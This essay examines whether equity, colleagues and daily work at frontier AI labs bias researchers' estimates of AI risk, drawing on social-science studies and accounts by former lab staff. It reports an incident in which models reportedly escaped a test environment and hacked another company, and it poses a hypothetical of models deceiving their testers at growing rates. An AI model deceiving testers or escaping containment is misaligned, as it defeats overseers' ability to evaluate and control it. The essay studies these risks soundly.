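Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied people whose stakes were much closer to an employee's equity. In 1981 poor families occupied land on the edge of Buenos Aires. The Argentine government later passed a law to buy the land and give it to them. Some of the original owners accepted the compensation and others went to court, so some families received legal titles while their neighbours did not. Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007), in *The Formation of Beliefs*, surveyed both groups years later. Families with titles were more likely to think that people can succeed on their own and that money is important for happiness. On an index of such pro-market beliefs, they scored 20 per cent higher than families without titles.

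Bénabou and Tirole cite this as evidence that stakes affect beliefs, and describe the titles as randomly granted. There was no lottery, but the titles depended on the decisions of distant landowners, which had little to do with what the squatters thought. That is nearly as good as random assignment. Interpreting the result is harder, because owning a home may teach a family something true about getting ahead, so the change may partly reflect learning. The survey questions were also about general outlook, and an answer about the importance of money can't be scored as right or wrong.

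Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, gave Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to randomly chosen people from a sample of 1,345 likely voters and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These people shifted their votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process. A direct financial incentive cannot explain the shift, because one vote could not change the value of a portfolio, just as one researcher's private estimate of AI risk cannot move Anthropic's shares. The new investors had become less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

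Owning shares seems to have made these voters pay attention to the danger of war. If people believed only what was comfortable, we would expect those whose savings depend on peace to persuade themselves that war was unlikely or harmless. A lab researcher's shares would also be worthless after a catastrophe, so equity might in principle make its owner more careful. However, peace was good for the Israeli investors' portfolios both immediately and in the long run, whereas an AI researcher who argues for delay may lower the share price now to prevent a disaster that might never come.

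Some Wall Street insiders bet their own money on housing before the 2008 financial crisis. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) compared the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who worked on turning mortgages into securities with those of 400 lawyers and 400 stock analysts who did not cover the housing industry. If the managers had known that house prices were about to collapse, they should have sold their own homes or at least avoided buying more property. On average, they neither timed the market nor showed any caution from 2004 to 2006, and some groups of them bought especially aggressively.

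These managers had a large k, because a mistake about house prices would cost them a good part of their own wealth. They made the mistake anyway, which is strong evidence that they were sincere but weaker evidence that their pay caused the error. People who were already optimistic about property may have been more likely to go into housing finance, and the managers' higher incomes may have led them to buy bigger houses. The study counts most clearly against the assumption that insiders privately know the truth and hide it for money.

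### When money leaves beliefs alone

Much of the evidence for motivated belief comes from experiments in which people accept good news more readily than bad. Bénabou and Tirole describe two in which participants learned how they ranked on intelligence or attractiveness. The participants responded to good news almost as much as they should have, and to bad news too little. In a third experiment, which involved money, college students who had underestimated average earnings by $1,000 raised their own expected income by $347, while those who had overestimated them by $1,000 cut theirs by only $159. But a student's future salary also reflects on the student, so this result does not separate the effect of money from the effect of pride.

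In *Belief updating*, Barron (2021) told participants they would earn more if one of two states of the world was true. They saw a series of random signals about which one it was and revised their estimates as they went. Barron found no sign that they gave more weight to good news, meaning signals that they would earn more. The average participant came very close to Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability. Individuals varied a good deal, but Barron found no sizeable group who favoured good news.

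*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) tested whether people are biased towards believing good news about the world at large. More than 1,500 people judged the reliability of messages on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality. They trusted good news no more than bad news. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for politics or for people's own performance. This counts against the idea that researchers play down AI risk simply because extinction is horrible to think about. If wishful thinking affects them, it probably depends on a more personal stake, such as a career or a reputation for good judgement.

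*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann et al., 2024) describes four experiments in which 1,116 participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which meant that they might receive an electric shock or lose money. Participants were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened them, and this wishful thinking was stronger when the patterns were hard to make out. Paying more for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. The wishful thinking disappeared when the patterns signalled a possible gain instead of a loss.

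This may explain why Barron found no effect. The participants knew how reliable each signal was, which left little room for interpretation, and they were anticipating a payment rather than fearing a shock or loss. Evidence about AI risk is more like the blurred patterns. If a model behaves badly in a test, one researcher may see an early form of misalignment and another a badly designed test, and more effort may not settle the question. The toy model leaves this out because it treats p as a single known number. A researcher who thinks the evidence would support anything from 5 to 30 per cent can choose the comfortable end of the range without feeling they have made an error.

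The difference between gains and losses is harder to apply to stock options, which may feel like a possible gain to a new employee. After a year of watching them rise, and perhaps taking out a mortgage that depends on them, the same person may see any fall as a loss. If the result holds outside experiments, wishful thinking should grow as people come to regard the money as already theirs.

### How closely these settings resemble a lab

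| Setting | What people had at stake | How long they had it before researchers measured the effect | Did chance decide who got it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle lawsuit | A few dollars or part of a grade | Under an hour | Yes |
| Mock Supreme Court | Only the exercise itself | Under an hour, or five days | Yes |
| Debating competitions | Winning a debate | Less than a day | Yes |
| Land titles in Argentina | The family's home | Years | Nearly |
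| Trading before the Israeli election | A small portfolio | Weeks | Yes |
| Housing finance on Wall Street | A career and its bonuses | Years | No |
| Frontier lab | Often millions of dollars, and a career | Months to years | No |

Anthropic's average employee holding, roughly $44 million, is millions of times larger than the sums in the lawsuit experiment, and nobody knows how the bias grows over that range. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 2011 experiment by Mayraz in which people who played farmers or bakers forecast the price at which they would later trade. Their forecasts favoured their own side, more strongly when more money depended on the price. But the experiment used laboratory-sized sums, and a large enough stake may also make people more careful. Real involvement seems to make the bias harder to correct. Stark and Milyavsky report that listing the weaknesses of their own case had reduced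 the bias in business students, but made no difference when researchers asked practising lawyers to do it for their live cases.

Like lab staff, the law students and debaters had to argue for a side, but they knew someone had assigned it to them. Lab researchers chose theirs, and many can give moral reasons for the choice. Having chosen could make the bias stronger, because admitting an error would reflect on their own judgement. It could also make the bias weaker, because someone who joined a lab to reduce a danger has a professional identity that depends on noticing it. An advocate in a mock trial has no such second role. The closest equivalent in these experiments is the students who played judges, whose predictions fell between those of the two sides.

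The Wall Street managers come closest to lab employees in pay and length of exposure. They were specialists whose industry depended on a belief about the future, and the crash that proved them wrong damaged their own finances. But house prices had a long public record, and within about three years anyone could see who had been right. Estimates of the chance of human extinction have no comparable record, and a researcher can be too optimistic for an entire career without being proved wrong. The managers also had little reason to think about a crash before they took their jobs, whereas risk-aware researchers have already thought about catastrophe, often for years, when they join a lab. None of these studies followed people who were later paid to build something they already feared.

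## Do a new job and new colleagues change how people judge its hazards?

*The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956), by the social psychologist Seymour Lieberman, tracked factory workers as they took on new roles and as some of them later left those roles. In the autumn of 1951, before anyone knew whose job would change, 2,354 workers at a Midwestern company that made home appliance equipment answered questions about management and their union. Over the next year, 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards, who represent workers in dealings with management.

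Lieberman surveyed both groups again at the end of 1952, along with workers who had kept their old jobs but had similar backgrounds and earlier answers. The new foremen had moved towards management's side more than those workers had, and the new stewards had moved towards the union's side, though the stewards' views had changed less than the foremen's.

Then a recession came, and the company needed fewer foremen. By 1954, 12 of the 23 were still foremen, 8 had gone back to the shop floor and 3 had left. Lieberman surveyed them a third time.

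| Opinion | The 12 who stayed foremen: 1951, 1952, 1954 | The 8 who went back: 1951, 1952, 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| The company is a good place to work | 4, 11, 12 | 2, 6, 4 |
| Management really cares about the workers | 1, 4, 8 | 0, 2, 0 |
| The union should not have more say in setting labour standards | 4, 12, 12 | 1, 5, 1 |

The reversal is hard to explain by the kind of people the company promoted. If management had simply picked workers who were already coming round to its view, losing the job should not have changed their minds back. The foremen also don't seem to have changed their views because they learned something lasting about the company, since they would still have known it when they returned to the shop floor.

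Eight people is a very small group, though, and a demotion gives anyone a reason to resent management. The opinions were also partly about whose side to take. Foremen no longer belonged to the union and had to enforce standards that the union wanted to influence, so they had reason to want it to have less say. These opinions are more like a researcher's judgement that their own lab does good, or the amount of risk they will accept, than an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

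The pattern was less clear among the 14 stewards who returned to ordinary work. Stewards did union business part-time and otherwise kept their old jobs and workmates, whereas becoming a foreman changed the whole working day. Joining a lab is more like becoming a foreman. If the role itself changes people's beliefs, researchers who leave should move at least part of the way back toward their earlier views, as Zarkesh seems to have done after leaving Anthropic. But workers on the shop floor had loyalties too, so a former foreman's opinions in 1954 were no more neutral than they had been in 1952.

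### Experts who work for different employers

Toxicologists' answers to whether a chemical causes cancer also vary with who employs them, even though this is a factual question, unlike how much power a union should have. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared the views of toxicologists and the public. A shorter version by Neil (formerly Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic describes an "affiliation bias" among the 170 members of the Society of Toxicology who took part. Those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

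The industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests predict effects on human health. But when asked about a test that had found evidence of cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to people.

This looks like motivated reasoning, because the toxicologists' trust in animal studies depended on what the studies found. But the pattern could also be reasonable, because laboratories often give animals far higher doses than people ever encounter. A toxicologist might therefore be reassured by a study that finds no cancer, yet think that a tumour at an enormous dose means little for ordinary exposure. The public, by contrast, trusted animal studies much more when they found cancer.

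Later surveys found similar differences in other countries. In Canada, *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that toxicologists' technical judgements were associated with their affiliation, gender and general worldview. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of British toxicologists, found that those in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities.

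Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, studied the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government also saw greater risks than business consultants and those at federal organisations or private research laboratories did.

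The split between federal and state scientists is informative because neither group was disinterested, even though both worked outside industry. At the time, the federal government was trying to establish a permanent store for nuclear waste in Nevada, and the state opposed it. Federal scientists worked for the project's owner, and some state scientists worked for its opponents.

Experts have the most room to disagree in this way where the science is weakest. The American toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal tests predict human harm, and Neil and colleagues call affiliation bias a natural outgrowth of that ambiguity. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that scientists' values also influence their views of risk, particularly at the limits of their expertise. Toxicologists have decades of data on chemicals that have already harmed people, but nobody has comparable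 data on AI systems more capable than any yet built.

All these surveys questioned people only once, so they cannot show that anybody changed their mind. Suppose 100 toxicology graduates are looking for work, and half of them think a common pesticide is safe. If 40 of that half and 10 of the other half go into industry, 80 per cent of the industry group will think the pesticide is safe, against 20 per cent of the remaining graduates. That gap of 60 percentage points will exist before the job has had time to change anyone's view.

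The surveys also don't show which side is wrong. Industry toxicologists may have seen reassuring data that their companies never published, while university toxicologists may find it easier to win grants for studying a chemical that sounds dangerous. Surveys that compare lab staff with the public have the same limits. Lieberman's study of foremen shows that taking on a role can lead people who once agreed to disagree, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement among toxicologists arose that way.

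### How colleagues change a newcomer's mind

Lieberman suggested two reasons why the foremen's attitudes changed. A new role brings a new group of people whose opinions count, and people like their own opinions to be consistent with their new tasks.

The psychologist Herbert Kelman gave more weight to the second reason. In *The Role of Action in Attitude Change* (1980), he argued that significant attitude change always occurs in the context of action, meaning behaviour that has real consequences for the person. He conceded that the claim was untestable as stated, because any exception could be dismissed as an insignificant change or a trivial action. It is more useful as a description of how careers affect people. Someone who admires medicine goes to medical school, and what they find there may deepen the admiration or end it. A risk-aware researcher who joins a lab to make AI safer is in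 much the same position, since their beliefs lead them to the job and the job then gives them experiences that could strengthen or weaken those beliefs.

Kelman also doubted that relieving the discomfort of inconsistency is the only reason people change their attitudes after acting. When the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat visited Jerusalem in November 1977, crowds of Israelis cheered and waved Egyptian flags. Before the visit, about 40 per cent of the Israeli public believed that Egypt really wanted peace, and an early poll afterwards put the figure at 90 per cent. Kelman, who was in Jerusalem at the time, saw joy and no sign of inner conflict. The visit was strong evidence about Egypt's intentions, and taking part made people think about that evidence. Opinion slid back considerably once negotiations ran into difficulty, so people in an excited group may be responding to real evidence and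 still make too much of it.

A newcomer's views can drift without any excitement if they hear mostly one side. Suppose a researcher arrives with a 20 per cent estimate of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 4, and hears ten new, equally good arguments over a year. Each argument for worry multiplies the odds by 1.2, and each argument for calm divides them by 1.2. The estimate stays at 20 per cent if the researcher hears five of each, but falls to just below 8 per cent if they hear two for worry and eight for calm.

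This researcher weighed every argument fairly and had no wish to be reassured, but mistakenly treated the ten arguments as a random sample of those that exist. That mistake is hard to correct because people can't easily estimate the strength of arguments they haven't heard. It could just as easily leave a researcher too worried at a nonprofit where everyone expects disaster.

Respect for colleagues makes the filtering stronger. A newcomer sees a senior engineer correctly predict which training run will fail, and sensibly starts to trust that engineer's judgement. The newcomer may then trust the engineer on questions where the engineer has no track record, such as whether people will be able to control much more capable systems. If four teammates share the engineer's view, the newcomer may count them as four more experts who agree, even when all four got the view from the engineer.

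People also want to belong, but this may affect what they say more than what they think. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. They conformed much less often when they could write their answers privately, which suggests that many had seen the lines correctly.

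Colleagues can sway a person's belief about AI risk more easily than their judgement of a line's length, because nobody can check the belief by measuring. Someone who doesn't voice an objection also never finds out whether it was a good one, and may stop thinking about it. Several lab employees have described this kind of social pressure.

### What Google's staff expected of Google

Between 2005 and 2007 Google ran an experiment that recorded where its staff sat and what they expected of the company. Employees could use a prediction market to bet on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so if a contract that pays 100 trades at 46, the traders collectively put the chance at about 46 per cent. Google used play money, which staff exchanged for raffle tickets, and the prizes came to about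 $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter.

In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) analysed bets by 1,463 Google employees. Overall, contracts on outcomes good for the company were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. The error was larger on questions with two possible answers, where the good outcome traded at 46 per cent on average, but buyers' losses imply that it happened only about 20 per cent of the time.

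Bad luck is unlikely to explain the Google employees' excess optimism, because the company's share price more than tripled over the period. The bias was also confined to bets on matters that employees largely controlled, such as finishing projects and opening offices, and didn't appear in bets on demand for Google's products or on outside events. An AI lab's staff control how well they carry out their safety work, but have much less control over whether the methods will still work on a far more capable model. By analogy, they might be too optimistic about their lab's competence but not about the underlying science.

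The bias was also about 4.4 points larger after a day on which Google's shares did 2 percentage points better, though this effect disappeared a day later. Traders' raffle tickets did not depend on the share price, so the link probably reflects mood or a general sense that the company was doing well. Nobody has checked whether swings in Anthropic's share price affect its staff similarly.

At Google, the newest employees were the most biased, which suggests that employees don't simply absorb a company's optimism over time. Employees with longer tenure and more trading experience made more accurate bets, and the bias shrank over the two and a half years.

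Part of that improvement was probably learning, because every question was settled by the end of the quarter and anyone who had been too hopeful lost their play money. Part of it was selection, since Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), who extended the research to Ford and a third company in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, found that less skilled traders tended to drop out. New hires may also have been keen on Google before they arrived, because they had just chosen to work there. Risk-aware researchers at AI labs made a similar choice, but they will get no quarterly result that shows whether they were too hopeful about extinction.

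Cowgill and colleagues also used the bets to study social influence, and found that employees who sat close together tended to bet the same way. If a colleague ten feet away had already bet on an outcome, an employee was 12 to 20 per cent more likely to take the same side. A five-foot wall between two desks made no difference, but people on different floors of the same building bet no more alike than people in different cities.

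Google moved its American staff about every 90 days, which made it possible to test whether managers had seated like-minded people together. Employees' bets resembled those of their current neighbours and of the people they had sat beside three months earlier, but not those of the people they would sit beside three months later. Google (2008) reported on its own blog that the similarity began shortly after people started sitting together.

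This is better evidence of influence than any comparison between employers, because it separates influence from selection. It is not evidence of error, because neighbours may share useful information. If one tells another that a project is running late, both are right to bet against it. Friendship predicted similar bets only weakly and professional relationships more strongly, which also suggests that people were sharing information more than trying to fit in.

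Most of the questions were minor and unrelated to the traders' main work, so people had little reason to research them and may have relied on what they overheard. Researchers who have read about AI risk for years should be harder to influence. But a researcher sits near the same few colleagues for months, and they may discuss AI risk every day.

### When everyone depends on the same project

Colleagues can also make bad news easier or harder to face. The economist Roland Bénabou modelled this in *Groupthink* (2013). In the model, people work on a joint project, and each person's future depends on what the others do as well as on their own work. When a warning sign suggests that the project is in trouble, each person can accept it, or explain it away and carry on.

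Bénabou's main result is that denial spreads when other people's denial makes your own prospects worse, and limits itself when it makes them better. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose accepting the truth brings dread equal to 100 times the chance of disaster, while explaining it away always does harm equal to 25, through nagging doubts and worse decisions.

In a group that takes warnings seriously, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. Facing that risk brings 20 units of dread, which is below the 25 units above which denial is easier, so everyone faces it. In a group that ignores warnings, nobody fixes anything, so the chance is 30 per cent, the dread is 30 units, and denial is easier. A newcomer to this second group who sees the risk clearly has an additional reason to look away, because their colleagues' denial has made the truth more frightening. The same people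 with the same evidence could settle into either pattern.

Now suppose the only danger is that a product will fail to sell, and that overconfident colleagues work harder and reduce the chance of failure from 30 per cent to 20. Someone surrounded by realists then has more reason to deny the risk than someone surrounded by optimists. A lab has both kinds of project, so on this reasoning its staff should disagree more about next year's sales than about whether the technology will kill them.

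Bénabou adds that denial tends to pass down a hierarchy, because a boss's mistakes affect a junior employee's future more than the junior employee's mistakes affect the boss's. He also says that everyone would agree in advance to protect colleagues who report bad news, but once the news arrives, people who are coping by ignoring it would prefer those colleagues to stay quiet.

How far this theory applies to AI depends on what lab staff fear. Outsiders who fear extinction have the same motive for denial, so that fear would not make lab staff more prone to it. Lab staff also have personal stakes that outsiders lack, and these depend partly on what their colleagues do. Bénabou's examples of corporate and government failures fit the theory well, but he chose them after the failures had happened.

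### Daily contact with a hazard

One of Bénabou's cases was NASA's space shuttle programme. The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals. The design was meant to keep hot gas from reaching the seals, but in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded one of them. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the seal would have held even if the erosion had been worse, and judged the next flight safe. When later flights brought worse damage, they repeated the analysis, each time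 comparing the new damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

She found that the managers and engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules and sincerely considered the risk acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather because the seals might not work properly in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The engineers had helped approve the earlier flights, so they had to argue against their own past decisions.

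Twenty-four safe shuttle flights were little evidence of safety, though they must have felt like a lot. Suppose an engineer initially thinks it equally likely that the shuttle fails once in 100 flights or once in 100,000. If the true rate is one in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row is still 79 per cent. After those flights, the engineer should put the probability of the more dangerous rate at 44 per cent, down from 50.

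People are usually less cautious than this about a run of safe experiences. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of gambles with people who learned them by trying the gambles. Those who learned by trying gave rare outcomes too little weight. Many had stopped after a few tries and had seen the rare outcome less often than its odds implied, or not at all. Someone who has used a dangerous machine every day without an accident also has a sample in which the rare outcome is missing.

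Yet the people closest to the shuttle were the most worried about it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked NASA staff how likely a shuttle was to be lost on a given flight. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, and managers as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, close to the engineers' estimate. The engineers handled the cracked turbine blades and scorched seals themselves, while managers mostly saw summaries with the conclusion that the shuttle was safe to fly.

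Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of science, also found in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, that the people who built and tested guidance systems knew how uncertain the accuracy figures were. People who relied on the systems and were committed to them, but had not produced the figures, were the most confident. People who opposed the technology also had low confidence.

If labs are similar, daily contact should affect staff differently, and averaging across them would hide the difference. A researcher who runs safety tests knows which ones a model could pass for the wrong reasons, while a colleague who sells the model to hospitals or explains the lab's policies to governments may know only that it passed.

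### A danger expected from later models

The shuttle had the same basic design on every flight, so each flight was a weak test of how dangerous it was. But the catastrophe that most worries risk-aware researchers would come from models more capable than today's. If that catastrophe requires abilities no current model has, another year of working with current models would pass safely whether or not future models are dangerous. That year is therefore no evidence either way, and a researcher who put the risk at 20 per cent at the start should still put it at 20 per cent at the end, unless they have learned something else.

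Familiarity may lower researchers' estimates of the risk. A researcher who corrects a model's silly mistakes all day may find it hard to fear its successor, just as someone who has raised a lion cub may feel safer than they should with the adult. Familiarity could also raise those estimates, because a researcher who watches each new model do things its predecessor could not may find a dangerous one easier to imagine than an outsider does.

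Current models provide evidence about future danger if that danger would give early warnings. Suppose tests would already have found an early form of the problem with 50 per cent probability if future models will be dangerous, and would have raised a false alarm with 20 per cent probability if they will be safe. A researcher who starts with a 20 per cent estimate of danger should lower it to about 14 per cent after seeing no warning, or raise it to about 38 per cent after seeing one. Lab staff are well placed to get this evidence because they can test models before release and look inside them.

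Lab staff are also the people most likely to get used to the hazards of their work. Suppose a lab forbids the release of any model that deceives its testers. One model does so in 1 test out of 1,000, but it is too weak to do any damage, so the lab makes an exception. The next model does it in 1 test out of 200. By then the staff have a method for measuring deception, a form for reporting it and a released model that caused no trouble. They may compare the new rate with the earlier 1 in 1,000 instead of with the original rule, which allowed no deception.

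Vaughan's account fits a future danger better than simple familiarity does. The staff in this example may not have lowered their estimate of catastrophe. They now accept more misbehaviour, and they set the new level while the models were too weak for it to matter. A seal that had survived some erosion would probably survive the same amount again in similar weather, but a rate of deception that was harmless in one model may not be harmless in a more capable one.

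## What do current and former lab staff say about their own views?

Few people who have worked at a frontier lab say the job biased them. Shaya Zarkesh is an exception. In a November 2026 letter to former colleagues at Anthropic, he wrote that he had begun to question the company's effect on the world while he worked there, but did not see the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left.

He lost confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better and became more willing to trust its rivals, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman. He did not give the probability he assigned to catastrophe, either while at the company or afterwards, so the letter is not evidence that working there made him think AI was safer.

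Zarkesh thinks the two changes are connected. Anthropic justifies building the most powerful models largely by arguing that it can't trust anyone else to lead, so employees who start to think better of OpenAI lose part of the justification for their own work. He wrote that this is extraordinarily uncomfortable for people whose identities are rooted in altruism, and that it unsettled him to think work he was proud of might have made the world worse. His biases were harder to recognise because his intelligent, well-meaning colleagues shared them.

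In the toy model of motivated belief, people get comfort from thinking the danger is small, whereas in Zarkesh's account they get it from thinking other companies are dangerous. Someone with the bias Zarkesh describes could stay very worried about AI, and might even overestimate the chance that a careless rival will cause a disaster.

Zarkesh used to describe Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter. But he did not realise then that the company's distrust of its peers might be making enemies of important partners. He ends the letter by urging his former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry, as he did.

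Zarkesh doesn't seem to have written the letter out of a grudge, since he praises Anthropic's safety research, its work on regulation, and its decision to delay a training run. But he also wants the labs to trust each other enough to agree to slow down, and his case is stronger if distrust of OpenAI is a bias. That distrust may be reasonable, since former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. Zarkesh's description of how his mind changed isn't enough to show whether he corrected an error or made a new one.

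### Jacob Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon had made a similar observation about Anthropic eleven weeks earlier. He resigned on 8 September 2026 with a post on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for about three years, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" there about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead (*Scoop*, 2026).

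Coxon and Zarkesh did different jobs and reached the same conclusion, which makes it more credible. But they may not have reached it independently, because Zarkesh had time to read Coxon's interviews first.

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, knew the argument for AI risk long before he worked on AI. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that at school he came across *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety work, according to a *Wall Street Journal* interview that Common Dreams quotes. He found the company's efforts earnest, but came to believe that no company could do this work responsibly.

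He explained the change in a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026). He said he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. As evidence, he cited AI systems solving long-standing mathematical problems and an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

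New evidence of that kind suggests learning. But Coxon also said that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that there is a decent chance of everything going wrong. Someone can believe for years that there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster and only later start to act as though it were true. In that case, the person's estimate stays the same, but their willingness to take part in the risk changes.

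In his resignation post, quoted by Calcalist, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are locked in a race to get there first. He told Booth that OpenAI had many more people than Anthropic who were there just for the money or had not really thought about the stakes. If he is right, much of the difference comes from selection, because the two companies attract different people.

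Coxon spent much longer at OpenAI than at Anthropic, but he said that OpenAI's history of leaks made candid discussion difficult and made it harder to tell what executives really thought. Anthropic's staff debated the risks openly. Coxon may have mistaken some worried OpenAI staff for unconcerned ones because they didn't talk about the risks.

Before he resigned, Coxon talked to many colleagues about leaving and found broad agreement that the industry was taking significant risks. He thought they stayed because they were fatalistic. They had accepted that the race was happening and decided that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Like Mara after her lab released a model with two tests unfinished, they still thought the danger was serious but no longer treated it as a reason to leave.

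Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months. He resigned after four, so he kept none. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right about the danger.

### Replies from people who stayed

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon within a day, and both kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track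 to have one.

Hubinger already took AI risk seriously before he joined Anthropic, having worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about extinction from AI for about two decades. His years at Anthropic evidently have not made him calm about AI or unwilling to criticise his employer's preparations. They may still have lowered his estimate, because "more than 10 per cent" could mean 11 per cent or 60. Detecting a change would require an earlier answer from him to the same question.

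Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) that Marks was speaking for himself, not the company. Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the companies' decision to keep building. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down".

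Marks's remark about seniority is some evidence against the idea that money and time at a lab make people less worried, since senior staff usually own the most equity and have often been there longest. But the pattern could also reflect who joined when. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. Suppose 100 early employees arrived with a risk estimate of 30 per cent and the job lowered it to 20, while 1,000 later recruits arrived at 10 per cent and stayed there. Even after falling, the early employees' estimate would be twice the recruits'.

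Senior researchers may also be more worried because they have better evidence. They are more likely to know about the most capable unreleased models and the plans for the next ones. Marks was giving his impression of colleagues, so his remark is not evidence for one of these explanations over another.

Some senior people at OpenAI sounded more worried too. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, posted hours before Coxon resigned that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). He was unsure of the answer, but his post is valuable because it shows that he had become more worried while still working at the lab. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as Axios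 reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Axios notes that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour established companies. If so, a researcher with equity would have a financial reason to sound alarmed. That might explain a claim that AI will soon be extremely powerful, but it is a poor explanation for Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling such AI, because companies preparing to sell shares do not normally want staff to say that.

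### Pressure at work without a stated change of belief

Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic on 9 February 2026, described pressure on how he and the company acted but said little about his beliefs. According to Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, he joined in 2023 and led the Safeguards Research Team from the time the company formed it in early 2025. Posting as mrinank, Sharma published his letter to colleagues and a short note to the public in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He wrote that he had come to San Francisco after his doctorate to contribute to AI safety. His work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one of the first safety cases, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use.

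He wrote in his letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in wider society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The Decoder took the letter to suggest that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles.

In his letter, Sharma does not say which decisions he had in mind or whether the pressure grew over time. He had written about it in more detail in internal documents, which confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing. He warned that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not only from AI, and gave no probability for any of them. He also had personal reasons to leave, including a wish to study poetry. His letter is some evidence that a safety researcher at Anthropic can feel pressure to act against their values, but it doesn't show that the pressure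 changed his view of AI risk.

In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (October 2026), Ivan Vendrov recalls a "fear-greed complex" that had paralysed him at Anthropic three years earlier. He writes that when he returned to the San Francisco Bay Area, he found it everywhere. People were worried, traded rumours about enormous funding rounds, and were hardly thinking at all.

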